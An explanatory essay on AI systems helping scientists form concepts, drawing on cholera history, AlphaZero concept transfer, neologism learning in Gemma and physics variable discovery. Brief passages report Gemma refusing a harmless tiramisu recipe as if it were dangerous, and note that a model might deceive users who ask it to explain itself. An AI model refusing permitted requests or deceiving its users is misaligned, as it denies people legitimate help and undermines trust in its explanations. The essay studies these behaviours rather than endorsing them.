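# AI as a collaborator in building scientific concepts: opportunities and risks in biology, mathematics and physics

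## What a scientific representation is, and how an AI system can help build one

A scientific representation is the set of variables, categories, definitions, notation and diagrams that people use to describe a domain. For example, chemists describe matter in terms of elements and bonds, and epidemiologists describe an outbreak in terms of cases and routes of transmission. The choice of representation determines which questions scientists can ask and which patterns they can easily see. A vocabulary is the set of named concepts that a scientific community shares and reasons with. Researchers in physics, biology and mathematics now use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for better representations. They may have a program search data for the right variables, or study what a trained model has learned that people have no word for.

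A new representation need not contain any new facts. The Asimov Press essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the London Underground map as an example. Until 1933, the map showed stations at their true positions, which made the crowded centre hard to read. The draughtsman Harry Beck redrew the network like a circuit diagram, with coloured lines and evenly spaced stations. Leaving out the true distances made the connections easy to see.

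### William Farr's cholera records

The stakes are higher in science because people act on its representations. William Farr headed the statistical work of the General Register Office, which kept England's register of deaths. Cholera killed 53,293 people in England in 1849, and Farr's report on the epidemic ran to about 400 pages. Most physicians then blamed cholera on miasma, foul air rising from rotting matter, and the report reflects that belief. In the extracts reprinted as the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, the entry for one week in June 1849 lists nine cholera deaths alongside the air temperature, rainfall, wind and atmospheric electricity.

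Farr's proudest result was a law relating mortality to height above the Thames. The historian John Eyler gives it in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (2001). If two districts lie at mean elevations of e and e′ feet, and C and C′ are their cholera deaths per 10,000 people, then

C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a), with a = 12.8.

The fit was remarkably good:

| Elevation (feet) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
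|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 10,000, from the formula | 174 | 99 | 53 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Deaths per 10,000, observed | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The pattern also held in the next epidemic. According to *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, a notice from March 1855, a life insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 per £1,000 insured for people living at elevations below 20 feet and £2 for those above 100 feet. Cholera spreads through water contaminated with sewage, and low-lying districts tended to get their drinking water from the dirtiest stretches of the Thames. Farr instead read the law as evidence for miasma, since vapours should be thickest near the river and thin out uphill.

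According to Eyler, Farr had data on water supply but put it in the wrong category. In his 1852 report, Farr compared London's districts by water supply and found the worst mortality where the water came from furthest downstream. He had also read the physician John Snow, who argued that people swallowed the cholera poison in food and water, and had summarised him accurately. But Farr classed sewage in the river as another source of vapour, and he cited estimates of how much water evaporated from the Thames to support the point. People often tell a simpler, less instructive story in which the data on water were missing. Asimov Press holds that Farr could not find the cause because he had organised his data around air quality, and *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* says the statistics covered only what miasma theorists thought important until Farr added the source of victims'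 water in 1853.

Progress came from a more specific question. In October 1853 the Register Office asked every water company where it drew its supply, and Farr learned that the Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, beyond most of London's sewage. A rival, Southwark and Vauxhall, still drew from the river in central London and sold to houses in some of the same streets. Snow calculated that in the first four weeks of the 1854 outbreak, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died of cholera at fourteen times the rate of Lambeth's. Critics fairly objected that this figure compared all the customers of the two companies, including those in districts that also differed in elevation and income. Meanwhile, the miasma theory was guiding policy. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts that for a period in the 1840s and 1850s, towns banned cesspits and channelled refuse straight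 into rivers, which was very dangerous because cholera spreads through water.

### What a neural network learns, and why people may not learn it too

Many AI systems used in science are neural networks, which also build representations. A network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. The input enters as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies and adds these numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, software compares the output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the lists produced by the middle layers contain the information about the input that helps the network get the right answer. These lists are the network's latent representation.

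Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, describe its two main parts. The first takes the sequence, together with similar sequences from databases, and turns it into increasingly abstract tables of numbers about the amino acids and the distances between them. The second builds a 3D model from those tables. Training uses errors in the final atomic positions to adjust both parts, so the tables come to hold the information the second part uses to build the model. The average error fell from about 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which made the predictions precise enough for biologists to use.

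This procedure does not reward intermediate numbers for matching a concept that a biologist could use. A machine concept, meaning a regularity that the model relies on, may be spread across thousands of numbers and have no name, though researchers have extracted some from the chess program AlphaZero. The model may also have no tidy concept and instead combine many small correlations into a good answer. Asimov Press imagines an AI system trained on Farr's records that could have found subtler correlations than Farr did and made useful predictions. It might even have internally combined elevation and position along the river into something close to "drinks dirty water". But its output would still have been a death rate, and physicians would probably have kept interpreting death rates as evidence about air.

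### Prediction, explanation and understanding

Prediction, explanation and understanding are different achievements. A prediction states what will happen, an explanation gives a reason why, and understanding is an ability that a person has. Philosophers long neglected understanding, treating it as a side-effect of having a good explanation, as Stuart (2025) notes in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*.

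AI researchers have relied most on an account of scientific understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) presents it as two linked criteria. People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without performing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving particles can see without an equation that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

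This criterion is attractive because one can test it by watching what people do. Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. It would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it makes its predictions. Krenn and colleagues consider AlphaFold, as of 2022, a similar black box, which gives no new understanding directly, although people might gain some by working with it. Even the best battery material ever found would bring no understanding if chemists could not apply the principle behind it to other materials.

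The criterion does not require the theory to be true. Farr's theory, though false, meets it well, because anyone who held the theory could see without the formula that deaths should fall as elevation increases. Krenn and colleagues set the question of truth aside in a footnote, and mention the view that false theories can produce genuine understanding. An AI system could therefore give people a concept that they grasp, use fluently and extend to new cases but that is wrong about causes, so intelligibility and truth need separate tests.

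### Microscope, muse or colleague

Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists about how computers had helped them to new ideas, and sorted the answers into roles.

A computational microscope lets people see what experiments cannot yet observe. For instance, simulations of the SARS-CoV-2 virus revealed that sugar molecules on its spike protein behave differently when the spike is open than when it is closed, which changed how researchers thought about such sugars in general.

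A system acts as a source of inspiration when it produces a surprising result that people then work out for themselves. In a computer search for high-pressure forms of ammonia, chemists expected a dense packing of identical NH₃ molecules but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar idea from acid-base chemistry, and could then apply that idea to matter under pressure without running a simulation.

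An agent of understanding would do that last step itself, recognising the principle and applying it to new cases. Krenn and colleagues found no example of such an agent in 2022. They proposed a test in which the machine teaches a theory to a human student and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the machine counts as having understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, concede that this test cannot be done at scale and ask for a version that a computer could calculate.

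A collaborator in building concepts falls between the muse and the agent. It proposes a variable, category or definition and may argue for it, but people decide whether to adopt the proposal and must be able to use it themselves. The system's autonomy is a separate matter. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes assistants under close human direction from "AI Scientists" that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their theories. Either kind could leave people with a usable concept or with a result they cannot follow.

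Krenn's own work shows both outcomes. To meet de Regt's criterion, his group built Theseus, a program that designs quantum optics experiments and presents each design as a simplified graph. From one graph, the physicists immediately saw why a method for entangling two-level quantum systems worked, and they extended it to systems with more levels. Krenn and two other physicists also used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, and got more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing detectors. Krenn and Champion report that after half a year of analysis the team could confirm the calculations but still could not say why the designs worked. The comparison suggests that the form of a system's answer affects whether anyone learns from it, but the evidence is only anecdotal, and the detectors may simply be harder to understand.

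### The easy problem and the hard one

All of these examples began with people deciding what to look for. Battleday and Gershman, who study cognition at Harvard, use that decision to distinguish what they call the easy problem from the hard problem. In the easy problem, a scientist fixes the input, the output and the measure of success, and an algorithm searches for the best solution. The search may take years of engineering. The hard problem is to formulate the task by specifying the domain (the phenomena the theory must explain) and the constraints (what the theory must respect, given what people already know). Scientists rarely do this only once. They revise the specification when they find a paradox or notice that the theory might cover more than they had planned.

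Oxygen is their clearest case. Eighteenth-century chemists held that a heated metal gives off an inflammable substance, phlogiston, yet lead gained weight when heated. They weighed solids and liquids but did not routinely measure the surrounding air, because most chemists on the Continent did not think air combined chemically with other substances. Antoine Lavoisier brought air into the domain, and could then require that the weights before and after a reaction balance. In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley built a program, STAHLp, that "discovered" oxygen from two beliefs about mercury by detecting a circularity and repairing it. But Rose and Langley had already picked those two beliefs from many conflicting observations and allowed a gas to count as an ingredient, steps that Lavoisier had to work out for himself.

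AlphaFold2 fits the same division. The original folding problem was to work out how a chain of amino acids moves into its final shape. Its human designers made the inspired choice to predict only the final shape, which let them use enormous databases of sequences that contain little information about the movement. As a result, AlphaFold2 gives no model of how folding happens, and Battleday and Gershman list the effect of a new mutation among the things it could not predict well.

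In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat tried to build a program that would also invent concepts. His Automated Mathematician started from simple ideas, combined and varied them, and kept the results that seemed interesting. It reportedly arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. But Asimov Press explains that many of its concepts were already implicit in how Lenat had represented mathematics in the program. He used Lisp, a programming language whose list operations resemble basic operations on sets and functions, so a small change to a piece of code often produced another piece of recognisable mathematics. Anyone who claims that a machine has found a new concept therefore has to show what its makers built into it.

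Battleday and Gershman judged in 2024 that existing algorithms could not solve the hard problem. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so that judgment needs rechecking in each field. But in August 2026 King still called it an unresolved challenge for a machine to transform its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

### How concepts change

The best-known account of how people build scientific representations is the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In periods of normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a set of theories, model problems and standards, and solve puzzles within it. As results that don't fit accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. Eventually a rival framework replaces it, and old words such as "mass" or "planet" take on new meanings. Battleday and Gershman say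 the hard problem also arises outside such revolutions, for example when a graduate student looks for a thesis topic.

Data alone may not settle which representation is better. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium, the ether. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink, while Einstein dropped it. Asimov Press notes that the two theories at first fitted the known experiments about equally well, and that Einstein's won because it was more fruitful.

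Can anyone write down the reasoning in such a step? Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, try to, with type theory, a branch of logic that assigns every object a type and restricts how objects of each type combine. They treat properties of a concept as types and propose rules for how concepts form:

- Property preservation: if a concept has a property, so does whatever one derives from it. The rule also runs backwards, from the result to the source.
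- Concept distinction: if two supposedly identical things have different properties, one keeps its property and the other must go. A librarian who finds the same title under both science fiction and history may decide that one entry is an error.
- Concept change: if two supposedly identical things have different properties, the concept takes on both. Avocado is savoury in Peru and sweet in Brazil, and someone who knows both countries may come to think of it as both.

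The main case is the relativity of time, following a reconstruction by the historian John Norton. Lorentz introduced a "local time", t′ = t − ux/c², where u is the observer's speed, x the position and c the speed of light, but he regarded it as a mathematical device with no physical meaning. Substituting local time into the equation for starlight gives a wave arriving from a slightly tilted direction. By property preservation, that wave should also be a fiction, but astronomers observe exactly this tilt, called stellar aberration. By concept change, the wave is both artificial and empirical. Applied in reverse, property preservation implies that local time is both as well, so it might simply be time. In that case, time depends on the observer's motion, because t′ depends on u.

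Aguilar and Aguirre acknowledge that the rules produce plausible guesses, not proofs. A deeper gap is that concept distinction and concept change start from the same premises and reach opposite conclusions, and nothing in the formalism determines which to apply. The paper applies concept distinction to the young Einstein's rejection of frozen light waves and concept change to local time, but in both cases the historical outcome was already known.

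*How are scientific concepts birthed?*, a shorter version from 2026, has a computer search for the eight-step path to relative time, using three search methods with 150 runs each. With built-in hints to narrow the search, a purely statistical method did best. Without the hints, only a method that added a neural network succeeded with any regularity. However, the researchers had supplied the labels "artificial" and "empirical" and the list of permitted steps, so the computer was solving what Battleday and Gershman call an easy problem.

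## Finding concepts that a machine uses and teaching them to people

Concept transfer means finding a machine concept, which people may have no word for, and teaching it to them so that they can use it without the machine.

Teaching a person a concept differs from explaining a single output. A chess program can show why a move is good by playing out the moves that would follow, but a player may understand that line and still not know what to do in the next game. The player has learned the concept only if they make better choices in positions the program has not explained. A verbal explanation may help but isn't essential, since chess teachers often give pupils a set of puzzles on one theme and let them work out the idea.

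The fullest attempt so far used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those numbers to explore sequences of moves, called lines, and picks the most promising one. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that they could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not.

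### How the study found its concepts

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this latent representation, and they write that direction as another list of the same length, v. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply the two lists item by item and add the results, giving the inner product v · z. Earlier research found many concepts that fit this assumption, but the method misses any that do not.

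Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, the search yields a best line and several weaker ones. If there is a reason why the best line is better, some concept should be more present along it than along the others. The task is therefore to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the best line after t moves and z⁻ₜ from a weaker line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector holds only what it needs. (A vector of nothing but zeros satisfies the formula as written, so a working version presumably also requires some minimum difference.)

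Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the best line gave (2, 5, 1) while a weaker line gave (2, 1, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) is a candidate because it scores the best line at 5 and the weaker one at 1. But (0, 0, −1) also works, with scores of −1 and −4. Because one comparison leaves many candidates, the researchers added more comparisons, using weaker lines that branch off from the best one at later moves. They reversed the inequality for plans to prevent something, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

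The researchers also had to choose which positions and layers to search for concepts. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because a concept that separates them is probably an advanced one. To choose layers, they fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set occupied. The count was 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters in one late layer, and 6,771 and 6,544 in another, although the raw positions were about equally varied. This is indirect evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a related pattern in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. They could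 detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

This search produces many vectors, most of them useless. Some represent ideas that players already know, and others fit only a single position. Other methods also produce long lists of candidates that somebody has to sort. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a latent representation as a few active items from a large dictionary.

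Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where that vector's inequalities hold. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play but chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others it had not seen. The student improved much more when trained on prototypes than when trained, as a control, on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

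However, the students trained on prototypes also outperformed those trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. So part of the gain came from prototypes being good chess lessons in general, which matters for interpreting the results with people.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of standard building blocks (basis vectors) from the latent representations of human games and another from those of AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt each concept vector as well as they could from k blocks of each kind:

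novelty = (squared error using human blocks) − (squared error using AlphaZero blocks).

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's blocks gave the smaller error for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. The score measures whether a concept shows up in AlphaZero's network's representation of grandmasters' games. Grandmasters might know an idea but rarely get to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

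### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship in some form of the game. The test had three phases:

- Baseline: each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
- Study: the player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best lines.
- Final test: the player solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

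The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the baseline and the final test, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
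| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Each studied different concepts, 13 in total. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, about seven times the reported standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of learning but much weaker.

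A bigger problem is that the paper describes no human control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test. The researchers did run that comparison for the student network. Players who have just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves without having learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players are less prone to it because they already search for non-obvious ideas. That's plausible, but these players often missed AlphaZero's ideas in the baseline test. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

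Chess also makes this kind of study unusually easy. The rules never change, and AlphaZero can supply any number of new puzzles with answers that are very probably right. A biologist testing a new concept this way might need a laboratory experiment for each answer.

### Coining words that people and models share

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they had no words for what AlphaZero had learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose creating such words. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where they seem to agree. New words (neologisms) would let people refer to a machine concept before they fully understand it, and combine it with the rest of their language.

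A new word can be useful even if existing words could describe the same concept at greater length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may always be possible, but point out that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to think of a houseboat. A good word also omits detail. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is accurate, but too specific to reuse elsewhere.

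Their method relies on how language models read text. A model splits its input into words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each, called its embedding. The researchers add one new word, w, with an embedding E_w, and freeze everything else in the model. They then solve

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is an answer that shows the concept and y_r is an ordinary answer. The loss L falls as y_c becomes more probable, both in itself and compared with y_r. For instance, a prompt might ask how to get promoted and request "a w answer", while y_c talks about being surrounded by water with no way to reach the mainland. After enough such examples, w means something like "involving islands". Because the rest of the model is frozen, its behaviour is unchanged whenever nobody uses the word.

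The training examples can convey a human concept to the model or a machine concept to people. To try conveying a machine concept, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Google's Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them itself. They trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stood for Gemma's own notion of "good". Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused, as though the recipe were dangerous, when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. Gemma did often give refusals its lowest scores, so the word revealed something real about the model. The effect was modest, with Gemma giving the "good" answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

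### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that a model could often explain its new word in ordinary English, which they call self-verbalisation. They trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, using 2,100 examples per concept. They then asked Gemma for synonyms and asked it twelve open questions about what answers that fit the word are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies to those questions into one description.

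A model's account of itself may be invented, so the researchers checked each account by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured whether Gemma's behaviour changed in the same way. In the table, 0% means Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% means behaviour as extreme as in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
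|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions did well on average, but Gemini may be partly responsible. Gemma's replies often displayed the trait they were supposed to describe, so Gemini could have inferred the trait from that display rather than from Gemma's explanation of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", and it could have happened with other concepts.

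In an early, informal experiment, the researchers trained a new word to mean single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One of them was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because, to people, the word seems unrelated, but it has a similar effect on models. According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so in one respect "lack" described the training examples better than the researchers' own label did.

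These results don't show that models share a secret language. "Lack" is fairly close in meaning to "brevity", and it produced only about two-thirds of the shortening in the training examples. In the later experiments, Gemma also offered "record" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, but it had no effect. "Detailed", an obvious synonym for the long-answer word, made answers slightly shorter. So whether a description sounds right to a person is a poor guide to whether it matches what the model does. The plug-in test is a better guide, but it only shows that a phrase works on a model. Neither neologism paper tests whether people learn anything from the new words.

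### Learning by conversation

A grandmaster who studies a fixed set of solutions cannot ask why a different move fails. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try out moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea and proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a language model actively helps a person to understand it over a long conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and gets wrong, and adapts its explanations accordingly. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the model's internal parts without its help.

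They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new concept named "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. This is a proposal, and the paper reports no such experiment.

The approach depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that it may be unsuitable for a model that deceives its users, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. But they suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal state, and look for contradictions between its explanations and what they observe.

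Evaluation is also hard because each learner's replies shape the lesson, which makes controlled comparisons difficult. The conversation also leaves no fixed result for others to examine, though Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end. A learner's sense of having understood is weak evidence, since a fluent tutor could produce it without teaching anything. It would be better to test the learner afterwards, without the tutor, on problems the tutor did not choose.

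### Concepts without descriptions, and descriptions without use

Some machine concepts may predict well but have no short description, and one of the chess concepts appears to be an example. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to a square where a black pawn can advance to attack it, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the black king. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White with the better position, but it would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

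In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it is not obvious what unites the two examples. The description would fit a great many good plans in chess, so it would hardly help a player choose a move. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Two puzzles is very little evidence, but the result illustrates how a person might learn something useful that neither they nor the researchers can state.

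A description may also be missing because the model failed to report what it learned. People can easily describe the concept "uses the word *like* a lot". Gemma learned the new word for this concept nearly perfectly, but its best synonym for that word was "single", which had almost no effect.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried a concept that is hard to convey by example. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the trained word, but only 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. If the same is true of people, a handful of prototypes, which is all the grandmasters got, will fail to convey some concepts, even useful ones.

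The reverse problem occurs when people can recite a concept but not use it. In a mild case from the chess study, the grandmaster who missed the quiet queen move could explain clearly, after seeing AlphaZero's lines, that it keeps a black knight out, protects a pawn and prepares for the later pawn sacrifice. But the same player missed two of the four new puzzles on that concept. An examiner who graded only the explanation might have given full credit. A test of concept transfer should therefore score what people choose in new cases and treat their explanations as additional evidence.

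Passing a choice-based test would therefore depend on whether a player can use a concept, not on whether they can describe it. That is the right way to judge whether transfer has happened. But scientists usually need the description as well, because colleagues have to be able to criticise a concept, which is hard when it exists only in one person's judgement.

### Do people just see what they already know?

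There is good reason to worry that teaching people machine concepts invites them to read familiar meanings into those concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that this name encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they themselves mean by sentiment. They would give it a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript *m* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out.

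A new name may make people more careful, but it can't show whether they have misunderstood the concept. To check this, learners can study examples of the concept and then take a blind test on new cases without labels. In some of these cases, the familiar idea and the machine concept must give different answers. The bishop puzzle is a good one because the usual principles of developing pieces and controlling the centre lead to the grandmaster's move, not AlphaZero's. A learner who had only relabelled those principles would keep choosing the grandmaster's move.

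Two comparison groups would make the test much stronger. One would study equally good examples unrelated to the concept, to rule out general improvement or a greater willingness to play unusual moves. The other would get only the familiar word or description. If the people who studied the concept did no better than this second group, they had probably learned no more than the familiar word or description conveys. The grandmaster study used new, unlabelled cases but neither comparison group, so it cannot rule out these explanations.

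Even a perfect score would show only that people had learned the machine's concept. The concept could still be wrong about causes, as William Farr's theory of cholera was. In chess, AlphaZero's playing strength is separate evidence that its ideas work.

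## Physics: variables and laws recovered from data

AlphaZero's designers gave it the board and the rules of chess, but physicists who study an unfamiliar system have to choose the variables and find the law that connects them. In a film of a swinging pendulum, each frame contains thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the pendulum's angle θ and the rate at which θ changes, are enough to predict every later frame. The law for these variables is shorter than any law for the pixels could be: the angle's acceleration is −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity and L is the pendulum's length.

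Most computer methods look for laws but not for the variables in them. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, notes that they usually rely on known variables, such as position and velocity. This approach fails when a system is new or when nobody can measure the right quantities.

### Sun-centred angles from Earth-based data

One way to find variables is to make a neural network summarise its data. Iten and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a system called SciNet from two connected networks. The first compresses the observations into a few numbers. The second receives only those numbers and a question, such as where an object will be at a later time. It can answer reliably only if the numbers contain everything about the system that the answer depends on.

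In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, θ_S and θ_M, and had to predict them at later times. This is difficult because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations, enough to span Copernicus's lifetime. The researchers required the numbers in the bottleneck to change by the same amount at every step. After training, SciNet stored two numbers, each a weighted sum of φ_E and φ_M, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The review *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) gives its prediction error as below 0.4%.

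Geometry explains why these angles work. If the planets move steadily on circles of radius r_E and r_M, then

tan θ_M = (r_M sin φ_M − r_E sin φ_E) / (r_M cos φ_M − r_E cos φ_E).

Here φ_E grows by about 6.9° every week and φ_M by about 3.7°. All the irregularity in θ_M comes from combining these two angles. A weighted sum of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily, so SciNet did not need to separate them.

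SciNet found good variables, but people supplied the idea that the planets go around the Sun. Iten and colleagues overstate the result a little when they stress that SciNet switched to a Sun-centred representation although its data contained only angles seen from Earth. The Sun's direction from Earth is φ_E (Earth's direction from the Sun) plus half a turn, so one of the two angles was already in the data. The other, φ_M (Mars's direction from the Sun), doesn't require a Sun-centred picture either. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger one. The larger circle turns with φ_M and the smaller one with φ_E, and for steady circular orbits this arrangement predicts exactly the same θ_M (Mars's direction from Earth) as Copernicus's.

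They also supplied the requirement of steady change. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes an extension of SciNet that simultaneously learns the variables and the equation for how they change. In the same planetary test, the extension also arrived at combinations of the two Sun-centred angles.

### How many variables does a film need?

The method in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from raw video, with the number of variables unknown. It first estimates the system's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of independent variables that can describe its state. Narrowing a network's bottleneck until its predictions fail may not reliably reveal this number, because very narrow networks are hard to train and might fail even when no variable is missing.

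Instead, they train a network with a wider bottleneck to predict the next frames, which turns each moment of the film into a list of, say, 64 numbers. Each list is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and if the system has two variables, the points lie on a curved surface within that space. To find the dimension, the program measures how the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, multiplies it by 4 on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions, so a factor of 16 suggests four variables. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers to exactly d numbers, which the researchers call neural state variables.

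A double pendulum, which has one rigid arm hanging from another, needs four variables: two angles and two speeds. The method estimated about 4.7. It estimated about eight for a lava lamp, about eight for an inflatable "air dancer" of the kind seen outside car dealerships, and about 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the right numbers for those. Even for the double pendulum, the researchers could interpret only two of the four variables they found. Those two roughly followed the angles of the arms, but the other two matched none of the speeds, energies and combinations that the researchers tried.

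This is unsurprising, because any system can be described by more than one valid set of variables. If a pendulum's angle and speed determine its future, so do their sum and difference, as do endless more complicated combinations. Training a network to predict accurately does not favor the set a physicist would choose.

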